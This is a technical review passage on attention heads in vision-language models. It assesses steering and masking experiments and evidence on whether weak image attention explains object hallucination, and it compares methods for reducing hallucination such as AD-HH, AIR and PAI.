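Weak steering also favours heads that already attend to the image. A strength of 3 multiplies the chosen cell's weights by about 20 and divides the other cells' weights by the same amount, before the softmax rescales them. If a head spreads 0.17 of its attention evenly over the four image cells, about the average image attention in the discovered sets, steering raises the chosen cell's share of the head's attention to about 0.51. If the head starts with 0.05, roughly the average in the random sets, the share rises to only 0.21. The pilot did not match random heads by image attention, so this difference could account for some of the discovered sets' advantage.

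The result at full strength also changed when Kadir and Sonntag drew random heads with similar image attention from the same layers. Four sets found with position questions then steered better than all 20 random sets. Kadir and Sonntag give this little weight because the average scores of the random sets still varied widely, from −0.29 to 0.43. Still, the negative result depends partly on the choice of control.

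### Consequences for gaze heads and visual retrieval heads

The gaze-head experiment is still good evidence that steering those 100 heads can redirect a description of a comic strip. Even at a steering strength of 10, Gandikota and Bau got 79.8% of answers to match the target panel, compared with 83.1% at 10,000. Steering random heads never got more than about 15% to match.

The claim that gaze heads are special in this respect is weaker, because a single random set is a poor baseline when random sets differ as much as they did in the grid test. However, Kadir and Sonntag did not repeat the comic-strip test with many random sets, so they haven't shown that random heads would do equally well there. On their photo grid, the gaze-type set from comics scored −0.003, which suggests that its control over the answer does not extend to every layout and question type.

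In a separate comparison on 11 tasks, the top 20 gaze-type heads scored 0.139 on steerability and one layer-matched random set scored 0.102. The difference between these two sets is small but statistically clear, though other random draws could have given a larger or smaller gap.

The necessity results support the central claim about visual retrieval heads, that models depend on some heads that attend to the described object. The effects differ greatly in size, though. Masking 20 retrieval heads reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy at drawing boxes from 91% to 20%, whereas blocking the top 20 heads from the question's words lowered the probability of the right ImageNet answer by only 0.02 to 0.04. But drawing a box is harder, and *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* removes a head's entire output, not just what it reads from the image.

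Using a single random set is less of a problem for necessity than for steering. The necessity scores of the 250 random sets had a standard deviation of 0.007, so almost any of the sets would have led to the same conclusion. This may not hold for other tasks and ways of masking, since layer-matched random heads mattered a great deal in Li and colleagues' document test.

The two studies had opposite results on which query position is best for finding heads. In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, masking the top ten heads found from answer tokens reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's box accuracy to 33%, but masking the top ten found from prompt tokens left it at 80%. In Kadir and Sonntag's ImageNet tests, the question's words worked better. Head sets found with description questions scored 0.116 and 0.126 from those words, but 0.030 and 0.010 from the answer tokens.

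The number of heads may be part of the explanation, since prompt tokens also did slightly better on the box task with 50 heads masked. Another likely reason is that the ImageNet test measures the probability of a letter straight after the prompt, before the model writes anything, so heads that collect image information during writing can't affect the result. Those heads can have much more effect on the box task, where the model writes many tokens.

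The ImageNet result is not typical of the other tests. Answer-token sets did fairly well on the grid with one hidden cell. In the five additional models, the one answer-token set tested was about as necessary as the sets from the question's words, or more so. The evidence against searching at the last token is much stronger than the evidence for preferring one of the other two positions over the other.

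### CoRe heads

In June 2026, Sun, Qiu and colleagues introduced another name, CoRe ("context-aware retrieval") heads, in *Mechanistic Insights into Functional Sparsity in Multimodal LLMs via CoRe Heads*. Their score adds up a head's attention to the relevant part of the image and averages it over the question's tokens. Kadir and Sonntag use the same calculation when they read attention at the question's words, so the two searches should find similar heads in the same model, although neither paper reports the overlap.

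Sun and colleagues tested more broadly whether the choice of images affects which heads a search finds. They searched for CoRe heads in Qwen3-VL-4B using photos, videos and two collections of documents. The top 5% on each dataset was roughly 58 heads, and about 30 of them were the same on all four, where chance would produce almost none. The rankings of all heads also correlated at 0.79 to 0.92 between datasets, but this is less informative because heads that rarely attend to any image will rank low on every dataset.

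Masking the top five heads lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on questions about long documents from about 45% to 27%, and masking 30 lowered it to below 7%. Masking the lowest-ranked heads had little effect, less than masking random ones. But the random heads were not matched by layer, and the lowest-ranked heads are an easy comparison because they are ranked low for giving the relevant region little attention.

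To remove a head, Sun and colleagues set all of its attention scores to zero before the softmax, which makes the head attend equally to everything instead of switching it off. The head then no longer selects among text or image tokens, and passes on an average of the whole document. As written, their algorithm zeroes the scores after applying the causal mask, so the head would even read later positions. The drop in accuracy shows that disturbing these heads is harmful, but not that accuracy depends on what they read from the image.

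Another experiment kept full attention only in the top CoRe heads while the model processed a video and the question. The other heads could attend only to nearby tokens and the first few tokens. With 8.7% of heads at full attention, Qwen3-VL-8B processed this input 2.1 times as fast, and its average score on a video benchmark fell only from 65.8 to 65.6. Most heads evidently don't need to attend to distant tokens at that stage. The result doesn't show that CoRe heads are the right ones to keep at full attention, because there was no comparison that kept other heads instead.

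### Checks for a new type of head

Kadir and Sonntag recommend several checks for claims about visual heads, and the problems in the other studies suggest a few more. A convincing claim about a new type of head should meet these conditions:

- The report names the question, query position, images and number of heads, and repeats the search on other samples to measure the noise.
- It gives the overlap with known types at several set sizes. The two strongest sets in the 12 searches share 85 of their top 100 heads but only about a third of their top three to eight.
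- The comparison uses many layer-matched random sets with similar image attention. A study that tests 12 sets needs about 240 random sets for each if a result is to survive the strictest correction.
- Masking cuts only the connection that the claim is about, and control sets show how much harm general damage would do.
- Steering works at several strengths, including ones that leave the heads some access to the text.
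- The test questions require the image. On one set of tasks made from MathVista, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 82.5% of the time with the real image and 85% of the time with a blank grey one.

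## Whether weak attention to the image explains object hallucination

A common explanation of object hallucination is that the model attends too little to the image and writes what usually appears in similar text. For example, it adds a microwave to its description of a kitchen because kitchens often have one. *HALMES* (November 2026), a method for reducing hallucinations, still links them to weak visual grounding and too much reliance on language patterns. If this explanation is right, models should attend less to the image when they write a hallucinated object than when they write a real one, even when the two words are otherwise comparable.

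### Lower attention in layers 5 to 18

*Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* contains the best-known evidence for a gap. LLaVA-1.5-7B described 2,000 COCO photos in detail, and its descriptions contained 4,397 real and 1,842 hallucinated object words. For each word, the researchers took the image attention mass in layers 5 to 18, averaged it over the heads in each layer and added up the 14 averages:

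SVAR = Σₗ (1/H) Σₕ m(l, h)

Here m(l, h) is the image attention mass of head h in layer l, and H is the number of heads per layer. SVAR (summed visual attention ratio) averaged 1.70 for words for real objects and 1.25 for words for hallucinated ones, so the image received about 12% and 9% of the attention per layer, respectively. SVAR was also higher for real objects in LLaVA-1.5-13B, Shikra and MiniGPT-4.

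The researchers also used the score to detect hallucinations. It reached an AUROC of 74%, meaning that a randomly chosen real word scores higher than a randomly chosen hallucinated one 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A small network that received each head's image attention separately reached 90.2% with layers 5 to 18, where the researchers think the model collects visual information, but it also reached 89.6% with layers 0 to 4. The attention differences between real and hallucinated words are therefore not confined to layers 5 to 18.

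They then increased the attention scores of image tokens in different ranges of layers while LLaVA-1.5-7B described 500 photos:

| Layers changed | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Caption F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 15.6 | 76.7 |
| 0 to 4 | 31.0 | 10.4 | 77.1 |
| 5 to 18 | 25.0 | 6.7 | 76.1 |
| 19 to 26 | 53.4 | 14.3 | 77.5 |
| 27 to 31 | 53.4 | 15.7 | 77.2 |

Increasing image attention in the first 19 layers clearly reduces hallucination in this model. But that doesn't show that too little attention caused the errors, since extra attention could outweigh a language habit even if the original amount was normal. The results are also sensitive to the strength of the intervention. CHAIRs was 41.6 at a strength of 0.4, 25.0 at 0.5 (the setting in the table), and 1.0 at 0.6, where the F1 score fell sharply to 49.3. Some of the improvement probably comes from shorter descriptions. In one published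 example, the description of a woman at a laptop shrinks from about 100 words to about 50 and no longer mentions anything in the background.

### Word position in the caption

*IKOD* (2025) compared real and hallucinated objects in captions from eight models. The hallucinated objects came later in the same caption, by 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points of its length, and their average image attention was 0.1% to 9.7% lower. Later words have more text to attend to, so their image attention would be lower even if image attention had nothing to do with the error.

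An invented example shows how much this can distort an average:

| Part of caption | Real words | Their image attention | Hallucinated words | Their image attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 800 | 0.12 | 50 | 0.13 |
| Second half | 200 | 0.06 | 150 | 0.07 |
| Whole caption | 1,000 | 0.108 | 200 | 0.085 |

Hallucinated words receive more image attention than other words within each half of the text, but less overall, because most of them are in the second half, where image attention is lower. This is an example of Simpson's paradox.

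Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, found this reversal in LLaVA-1.5-7B, using captions of 5,000 COCO photos and the same layers, 5 to 18. Averaged over whole captions, image attention was higher for real objects than for hallucinated ones. But when they compared words at the same position in the caption, it was at least as high for hallucinated objects at most positions.

Repeated mentions also lower the average attention to the image for real objects. The model attends less to the image when it repeats an object than when it first mentions it, and it repeats real objects more often than hallucinated ones. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference between real and hallucinated objects largely disappeared. Their measure covers only the 20 most attended patches, so it could miss a difference in the attention spread thinly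 over the rest of the image.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, tested SVAR itself. They compared it with a detector that looks at neither the image nor the model and simply treats later words as more suspicious. These are the AUROC values for first mentions of objects in captions of 5,000 COCO photos:

| Model | SVAR | Word position alone |
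|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 81.1 | 83.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 81.4 | 83.2 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 88.7 | 88.5 |
| InternVL2-8B | 81.0 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.3 | 73.9 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 76.2 | 72.2 |

Position alone does slightly better than SVAR in both LLaVA models. In the three newest models, SVAR is four to five points better, so it may contain some information that position does not.

Two detectors can perform equally well for different reasons, so the researchers also changed the position of words directly. For objects mentioned in the fifth sentence of a caption or later, they deleted all the earlier sentences. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, attention to the image rose and the detector rated the objects as less likely to be hallucinations. To separate the effect of position from that of the deleted content, they also tried replacing the earlier sentences with neutral text unrelated to the photo.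 By this comparison, position accounts for about 93% of the change in the SVAR detector's score.

They then gave LLaVA-1.5-13B the original captions with a blank grey image in place of the photo. SVAR distinguished real from hallucinated objects almost as well as before, so in this model it evidently does this mostly without using the photo's content.

### Whether position hides a real effect

A reasonable objection to holding position fixed is that doing so may also remove part of the effect of attention. *IKOD* argues that later words are wrong more often because the growing text draws attention away from the image. If so, position would affect errors by changing attention.

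But image attention varies between words at the same position. If low attention caused many hallucinations, words with less image attention should be wrong more often than other words at that position. Zohrabi and colleagues found no such pattern in their averages, though it could still exist in particular heads.

Chen, Yang and colleagues suggest that models usually describe large, obvious objects first and small, uncertain ones later, which would make later words less reliable regardless of attention. To test this, they asked LLaVA-1.5-13B to begin with the smallest or least obvious things in the photo. Hallucinations then appeared much earlier in the captions, and SVAR's performance fell almost to chance. To make the comparison fair, they mainly used objects that the model mentioned under both prompts. Hallucination therefore doesn't require a long preceding text, and the difficulty of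 the objects probably explains part of the usual rise in hallucinations towards the end of a caption.

### Equal attention in later layers

Wang and colleagues looked at different layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, 20 to 27, where attention from object words to the image peaks. In captions of 500 COCO photos, they found no systematic difference in this attention between real and hallucinated objects. In both cases it concentrated on particular regions of the image.

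This contradicts the earlier result less than it seems to. Wang and colleagues number the layers from 1 and *Devils in Middle Layers* numbers them from 0, so Wang and colleagues' layers 20 to 27 are layers 19 to 26 in the other paper. These layers are all outside the range that SVAR covers. Extra image attention in them also left CHAIRs practically unchanged, as one would expect if a lack of attention there were not the problem.

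Wang and colleagues did not match words by their position in the caption. If image attention in these layers also falls as a caption gets longer, equal averages would mean that hallucinated objects receive more attention than real ones at the same position.

*Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) compared image attention, averaged over all layers and heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B, in 1,000 outputs with hallucinations and 1,000 without. It found no significant reduction in the outputs with hallucinations. This average could easily miss a difference in a few layers, but the result counts against the idea that the model generally ignores the image when it hallucinates.

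Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *When Looking Is Not Enough*, describe a case in which LLaVA-1.5 gave a wrong answer while its attention to the image was especially high. Asked whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body, the model said yes when the right answer was no. The wrong answer became the more likely one in the middle layers, while image attention was high, and image attention peaked at the layer that produced the answer.

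Cao and colleagues also examined wrong answers on part of the MME benchmark by decoding the model's answer at different layers. At the layer with the most image attention, the decoded answer was right in 7.7% of cases. At the layer where attention varied least between neighbouring patches, it was right in 43%. They conclude that the spatial pattern of attention is more informative than its amount. But the questions have yes-or-no answers and the sample contains only cases where the model's final answer was wrong, so a layer where the answer was not yet determined could be right about half the time by chance. The results still show that high image attention can accompany an error.

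### What the attended patches contain

Even when a model pays a normal amount of attention to the image, the patches it attends to may not support the word it writes. Wang and colleagues tested this by applying the logit lens to the patches that each object word attended to most in layers 20 to 27. When the model wrote "suitcase" for a real suitcase, the patches decoded to fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When it hallucinated a cell phone, it attended to a blurry patch on the ground that did not decode to anything like a phone.

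They turned this into a detector that decodes the three most attended patches and flags the object as hallucinated if none of the decoded words is close enough in meaning to the object's name. On captions of 500 COCO photos, it reached an F1 score of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for SVAR. Precision and recall were both close to 80%, so the match between word and patches is a useful but unreliable sign. The errors are unsurprising, because Neo and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of the tokens on large real objects decoded to the right class name.

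Chen, Yang and colleagues also found that the content of image tokens provides information that position does not. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, combining position with SVAR and another attention score gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.53, hardly better than position alone. Adding three methods that examine the content of the image tokens raised it to 0.66. One of them, internal confidence, measures how strongly any image token decodes to the object's name. Its performance dropped to chance or below with the blank image, so it depends on the photo.

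### Visual uncertainty and contextual prior

A mismatch between a word and the attended patches does not show why the model chose the word. To find out whether those patches prompted it, Wang and colleagues masked them:

1. They averaged the hallucinated word's attention to each patch over layers 20 to 27.
2. They covered the most attended patches in the photo.
3. They had the model describe the photo again and checked whether the hallucinated object came back.

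If the object disappears, Wang and colleagues call the error visual uncertainty. For example, a round, ceramic-looking area may have prompted "bowl", or a dark, blurry rectangle may have prompted "cell phone". If the object comes back, they call the error a contextual prior, meaning that the rest of the scene makes the object likely, as with the microwave in the kitchen. In these cases the word's attention moves to other patches, which often decode correctly to objects in the photo. Wang and colleagues think the model has learned to attend to some region before it names an object, even when the region does not determine the name.

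In LLaVA-1.5-7B, hallucinations from visual uncertainty were about twice as common as those from a contextual prior. Weak attention doesn't explain either type well, because the model attends strongly to the image in both. But with a contextual prior, the model does rely on language patterns, as the weak-attention explanation usually assumes, and it names objects that are likely to be there.

The ratio is only a rough estimate. Any change to a photo can lead the model to write a different caption, so some hallucinated objects would disappear whichever patches the researchers covered. Covering the same number of random patches would show how many. A hallucinated object may also remain even though the covered patches helped cause it, because the confusing region may extend beyond them and prompt the same word again.

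Wang and colleagues used a different remedy for each type. For visual uncertainty, they kept the caption written from the masked photo. For a contextual prior, they mixed the model's word scores with the scores decoded from the most attended patch, which favours what that patch shows. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIRs fell from 49.8 to 26.8 and CHAIRi from 20.4 to 10.0. On the AMBER benchmark, captions still mentioned 51% of the objects in the photos.

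In the same comparison, PAI reduced CHAIRs to 29.8. PAI increases attention to the image, while Wang and colleagues' method works partly by hiding what the model attended to. Because the two methods have similar effects, a method's success is weak evidence for the theory that inspired it.

### Removing a few image tokens

Che, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EAZY*, found that hallucinated objects often depend on a handful of image tokens. In their main example, LLaVA-1.5 listed apples and oranges on a fruit stand that had neither. When the researchers zeroed the 14 image tokens that these two words attended to most, the apples and oranges disappeared from the description, and kiwis, which were in the image, appeared. Zeroing just three tokens in an area showing papayas was enough to produce the same change.

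To test this more widely, the researchers collected 200 COCO photos that consistently led to hallucinations and zeroed the five most attended tokens for each hallucinated object. This removed about 74% of the hallucinated objects and cut the share of descriptions with any hallucinated object from 100% to 32%. Zeroing eight tokens per object removed about 80% of the hallucinated objects, while doing the same for real objects removed only 10% of them.

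This is hard to explain if the model was simply ignoring the image, because many of these errors seem to depend on specific visual evidence that the model misinterpreted. The proportion is also reasonably close to the two thirds that Wang and colleagues attributed to visual uncertainty, although the 200 photos are not a random sample.

The contrast with real objects is less informative than it looks, because a real object often covers dozens of patches and the model can still recognize it without eight of them. The few real objects that disappeared tended to be small or at the edge of the photo. When Neo and colleagues replaced the tokens covering a whole object, LLaVA-1.5 became much worse at naming it. A fairer test would compare hallucinated objects with real objects about the same size as the region the model misread.

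The fruit stand example contradicts Wang and colleagues' account in one respect. The three papaya tokens decoded to "apple" and "orange" under the logit lens, so the attended patches matched the hallucinated words. A detector that looks for a mismatch can catch objects that the image tokens don't support, but it would miss both fruits because the mistake is in the image tokens themselves.

### Object words that hardly depend on the image

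Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-Negative Tokens*, reached a conclusion closer to the original explanation. They measured how much each word in a caption depends on the image by comparing its probability with the clean photo, p, and with a version almost completely hidden by noise, p*:

d = (p − p*) / max(p, p*)

If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2 when they add noise, d is 0.75 and the word clearly depends on the image. If it falls only to 0.7, d is 0.125. They call a word image-invariant if its d is between −0.25 and 0.25.

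In captions that a fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote for 500 COCO photos, most hallucinated objects were image-invariant, and about 95% were within three tokens of an image-invariant token. Shen and colleagues conclude that these hallucinations come mainly from language generation rather than poor visual processing.

The figures do not support such a strong conclusion. Most tokens in a caption are image-invariant, so almost any word appears near one. Most of the words for real objects were also image-invariant, so this property does not distinguish a hallucination from a correct word.

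The noisy run also keeps the text the model had already written with the clean photo. If that text mentions a plate and a fork on a table, "knife" may be likely with or without the photo, but the plate and fork came from the photo. The measure shows that a word needs little further information from the image at that point. Wang and colleagues had the model write the whole caption again after masking, so a patch could also affect whether the hallucinated object appeared by changing earlier words. This difference helps explain why the same error can look language-based in one study and visual in another.

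Shen and colleagues then changed the weight given to each word during fine-tuning. If hallucination came from depending too little on the image, giving more weight to words that depend on the image should reduce it. The table shows CHAIRs for five combinations of model and training data. Words with a negative d are more likely with the noisy image than with the clean one.

| Model and data | Ordinary training | More weight on words with positive d | More weight on words with negative d |
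|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, detailed captions | 54.2 | 56.8 | 51.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mixed instructions | 57.0 | 52.2 | 48.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, detailed captions | 54.6 | 52.4 | 51.0 |
| PaliGemma-3B, detailed captions | 51.0 | 52.8 | 47.8 |
| Bunny-8B, detailed captions | 44.4 | 44.0 | 40.4 |

Training a model to rely more on the image does not reliably make it hallucinate less. Emphasizing image-dependent words increased hallucination in two of five cases and reduced it in three. It also raised recall in all five, which suggests that the models named more objects. Emphasizing words that were less likely with the clean image reduced hallucination every time, by three to eight points.

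### Opposite changes in different heads

Averages over heads can hide changes that go in opposite directions. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, looked at each head separately in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They recorded how it divides its attention between the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the model's own answer. A head's average division over correct words is its "faithful role". They measured how far the head departs from that role at a particular word:

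r = (current share − usual share) / usual variation

Suppose a head normally gives the image 0.40 of its attention, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If it gives the image 0.25 at some word, r is −3. If another head rises from its normal 0.10 to 0.25 at the same word, the average over the two heads does not change, although both have moved away from their normal levels.

Within the same model and task, some heads attended more to the image for hallucinated words, while others did so for correct words. The overall direction of the difference also varied between captions and POPE questions. The two tasks are not quite equivalent, because the researchers inserted both "Yes" and "No" as answers to the POPE questions and counted the wrong one as hallucinated, even if the model would not have chosen it.

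To control for position, they paired each hallucinated object with a correct one at a nearby position in the same caption. The pattern of attention differences across heads was similar in independent halves of the data (cosine similarity 0.76 to 0.996, depending on model and task). Removing the normal effect of position on each head hardly changed this result. So the attention differences between correct and hallucinated words seem real, but they vary by head and are not a general fall in image attention.

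Keeping the heads separate also made detection much better. For captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, a linear classifier reached an AUROC of 82.7% using attention shares averaged over each layer's heads and 92.6% using each head's share separately. These figures don't control for position in the caption, which the classifier can partly infer from how much attention goes to the model's own text.

Other results confirm that position matters a great deal for such detectors. Zohrabi and colleagues built a detector that uses head-level attention, the model's confidence, word position and repetition, then used it to choose or edit captions. Averaged over three ways of producing captions with LLaVA-1.5, CHAIRs was 19.4 with all these inputs, 22.0 without head-level attention and 36.1 without position and repetition.

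Wang, Jin and colleagues also grouped the hallucinated objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions by how attention differed from that for correct words at similar positions, and found three groups. Attention to the image was unusually high in one group and unusually low in another, while in the third the model attended unusually strongly to its own text. Only the group with low image attention directly fits the claim that models hallucinate because they attend too little to the image. The researchers note that they cannot tell whether any of these differences causes the error, follows from it or is part of an attempt to correct it.

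### Why the studies disagree

The main comparisons of captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B measured different things:

| Study | Attention measured | Words matched by position | Image attention for hallucinated objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Devils in Middle Layers* | Layers 5 to 18, all patches, average over heads | No | Lower |
| Zohrabi and colleagues | Layers 5 to 18, top 20 patches, average over heads | Yes | Similar or higher |
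| Wang and colleagues | Layers 20 to 27, all patches, average over heads | No | Similar |
| Wang, Jin and colleagues | All layers, each head separately | Yes | Higher or lower, depending on the head |

Position explains most of the conflict between the first two rows, and the choice of layers explains why Wang and colleagues' result can differ from both. The choice of heads also matters. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification* (2026), for instance, found especially strong attention to text in heads whose removal affects hallucination, and averaging over all heads would dilute this pattern.

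All four comparisons include visual sink tokens, so total attention to the image can stay the same even if attention shifts from informative patches to sinks. The total could also fall only because attention to sinks weakens, without affecting the answer.

Sinks may especially affect the measure used by Zohrabi and colleagues, because the 20 most attended patches probably include most of them. In an example of sink-dominated heads from *Look Clearly Before Answering* (2026), the ten most attended patches all showed background, and the patch that showed the answer received only a tenth as much attention as the sinks. Chen, Li and colleagues found that in some heads, inert tokens receive a larger share of image attention for hallucinated words, which also suggests that where the attention goes matters.

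Even a measure of image attention that excluded sinks would group together different kinds of error. *Beyond Attention Imbalance* (2026) examined attention maps from one middle layer of a model answering POPE questions. It found that the model sometimes attended to the right region but misread it, and at other times attended to irrelevant regions. More attention to the whole image would not obviously help with either error, because the model already attends to the relevant patches in the first case, and a uniform increase would also raise attention to the irrelevant regions in the second.

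## Heads that drive hallucinated objects, and what happens when they are changed

Attention weights recorded during a hallucination can't show which heads caused it. A more direct test is to remove a head and check whether the hallucinated word becomes less likely. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, did this for every head of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They had the model describe 1,500 COCO photos, then set the output of one head at a time to zero and recalculated the probability of each object word, leaving the text before it unchanged. A head's influence on hallucinated words is

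I(h) = (1/m) Σₜ [P(yₜ) − P₋ₕ(yₜ)]

The sum covers the m hallucinated words. P(yₜ) is the probability the intact model gives word yₜ, and P₋ₕ(yₜ) is the word's probability with head h removed. If removing a head lowers the probability of "microwave" from 0.60 to 0.55, the head's influence on that word is 0.05.

Some heads support object words in general, including correct ones. Yang and colleagues therefore calculate the same average for correctly named objects and subtract it:

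contrastive influence = I(h) on hallucinated words − I(h) on correct words

The paper calls the heads with the highest values hallucination heads. A head's influence on hallucinated words alone turned out to be a poor guide to which heads to edit. The 20 heads with the highest values and the 20 with the lowest both lie mostly in the middle and late layers. The published values run from about −0.01 to 0.01, so even a prominent head changes the probability of hallucinated words by only about one percentage point more than that of correct words.

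The subtraction may not isolate hallucination completely. If the model assigns lower probabilities to hallucinated words, removing any helpful head will change those probabilities more. For example, lowering a word's score by 0.2 reduces a probability of 0.50 to 0.45, but 0.95 only to 0.94. Hallucinated words also tend to come later in a caption, so a head that attends to earlier text may seem to favour them only because there is more of that text.

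Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification*, use the same difference but divide it by its variability:

effect size = contrastive influence / √(σ²_hallucinated + σ²_correct)

The two variances measure how much the head's effect varies from word to word. A head with a modest but consistent effect can therefore rank above one with a large effect on a few words.

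Setting a head's output to zero can also put the model in an unfamiliar state. To avoid this, *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) takes prompts whose text contradicts the image and replaces one head's output with its output from a run without the contradiction. The head is labelled as driving the hallucination if the model then favours the hallucinated answer less, and as resisting it if the model favours that answer more. "Driving" and "resisting" describe the head's effect on the answer, not what information it processes.

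Both methods test one head at a time, so they can miss heads that compensate for each other. *Intervene-All-Paths* (2025) argues that hallucinations don't arise from a single causal path, which would limit what editing any one set of heads can achieve.

### Attention to text and the base language model

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the hallucination heads that Yang and colleagues found give text 4.75 times as much attention as the image. In the heads with the lowest contrastive influence, the ratio is 1.35. Sun and colleagues, who call this ratio modality-wise attention imbalance, found similar values of 5.1 for the 20 heads with the largest effect on hallucination, 2.4 for the average head and 1.5 for the 20 heads at the other end of the ranking.

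Both studies trace the preference for text to Vicuna, LLaVA-1.5's language model. They gave Vicuna the same captions with a placeholder instead of the image and compared each head's attention over the generated text with that of the same head in LLaVA. Sun and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.81 between the two models for hallucination-sensitive heads and 0.69 for insensitive ones. Yang and colleagues also repeated LLaVA's training on images and found that the attention maps of the top three hallucination heads changed more slowly than those of the three lowest-ranked heads.

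This suggests that training on images leaves some behavior learned from text almost unchanged. That doesn't explain why the behavior would be harmful, because useful heads also appear to come from the language model. Vision-language models built on the same language model share most of their visual retrieval heads, and they can hardly locate an object without them.

Sun and colleagues also define the imbalance of a single token as its share of attention divided by its share of the information that helps predict the next word. A value of 1 means the token gets attention in proportion to its usefulness. In one caption, a line break had an imbalance of 98, and the hallucinated words "car" and "vehicles" followed it. They report that hallucinations typically appear within 15 tokens of such an imbalanced token.

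That is weak evidence of a cause. Line breaks also draw heavy attention in text-only models, and 15 tokens is a wide window. A token counts as imbalanced only if its value is more than one standard deviation above the average of each caption's highest value. At most half of the captions can exceed such a threshold, and usually far fewer do, but LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated in 52% of captions in the same study.

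### Reducing attention to text

If too much attention to text causes the errors, reducing it in hallucination heads should help. Yang and colleagues tested this on 500 COCO photos by multiplying these heads' attention weights on text by a factor between 0 and 1. The share of object mentions that were hallucinated fell clearly, and by more than when they changed random heads. Multiplying the attention weights on the image by up to 3.5 had no such effect. Yang and colleagues suggest that text vectors contain directions that no combination of image vectors can reproduce, so extra image attention can't cancel what the text adds.

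Removing all text attention from these heads made the captions worse, so the decoding method AD-HH removes it selectively. For each new word, it checks 20 heads and sets the text weights to zero in those with more than 0.4 of their attention on text. A second method, TF-HH, fine-tunes 30 heads and the model's output layer for only 200 steps, with a penalty on attention to text.

AIR, the method of Sun and colleagues, also edits 20 heads. When a head's text attention exceeds a threshold, AIR multiplies its text weights by 0.1 and its image weights by 3.5. It also makes attention more even across tokens. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. MM-Vet is a general benchmark of open-ended questions, and higher scores are better.

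| Study and method | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, unedited | 51.8 | 13.3 | 31.4 |
| AD-HH | 29.6 | 8.0 | 34.3 |
| TF-HH | 35.0 | 8.7 | 32.5 |
| Sun and colleagues, unedited | 51.8 | 13.7 | 27.6 |
| AD-HH | 35.2 | 8.8 | 23.5 |
| AIR | 28.8 | 8.6 | 32.0 |

Both studies found that AD-HH reduces hallucination, but the MM-Vet score rose by about three points in one study and fell by four in the other. Sun and colleagues used a higher threshold of 0.5, but a higher threshold triggers the edit less often, so it doesn't easily explain the drop.

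Most of AIR's effect comes from changing the balance between text and image, which alone lowered CHAIRs to 32.1. Making attention more even lowered the score only to 48.6. Sun and colleagues report that increasing the image factor helped up to a value of 3.5, unlike in the earlier experiment, but they also strongly reduced text attention. With a factor above 17.5, the model produced only repetitive text.

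### Vision-aware head divergence

Looking for heads that respond to the image is an alternative to looking for harmful ones. Earlier work on text-only models had separated heads that draw on the context from heads that recall what the model learned in training. *Cracking the Code of Hallucination in LVLMs with Vision-aware Head Divergence* (2024) builds on this distinction. It compares each head's output with and without the image while the model writes a word:

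VHD(h) = d(output of h with the image, output of h without the image)

where d is the distance between the two output vectors. A head that ignores visual information produces nearly the same vector both times and scores close to zero. Only a few heads score high.

VHD measures how much a head's output changes when the image is removed. It doesn't use attention weights, so a head can't score high just by attending to a visual sink whose vector adds almost nothing. But a later head can score high without attending to any image tokens, because the question's words also carry information about the image by the middle layers. VHD also doesn't measure whether the change makes the right word more likely.

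The method built on this measure, vision-aware head reinforcement, amplifies the outputs of heads with high divergence. It reduced LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRs from 49.68 to 33.32 at a similar caption length, so shorter captions can't explain the improvement. Using one fixed set of heads worked much worse, perhaps because which heads respond most to the image depends on what it shows. AD-HH, by contrast, always monitors the same 20 heads.

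### Boosting the image and suppressing heads

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) weakens the text contribution of selected heads. *See Only When Needed* (Lei, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) increases image attention only when the model is uncertain. The table compares both methods with two earlier ones.

| Method | What it changes | When |
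|---|---|---|
| PAI (2024) | Increases attention to all image tokens and discounts words that are likely without the image | For every word |
| SPIN (2025) | Suppresses heads that give the image little attention | For every word, with a new choice of heads |
| Causal route gating (2026) | Weakens what selected heads contribute from text | For every word, in heads whose text and image contributions conflict |
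| Context-aware intervention (2026) | Increases attention to image tokens, especially those similar to the current text | In late layers, when the model is uncertain |

PAI's second step is a form of contrastive decoding. For each possible next word, it calculates

new score = λ · p(word with image) − (λ − 1) · p(word without image)

Suppose λ is 3. If "microwave" has a probability of 0.5 with the image and 0.4 without it, its new score is 0.7. If "kettle" has probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, its new score is 1.0. "Kettle" now ranks above "microwave" because its probability depends more on the image.

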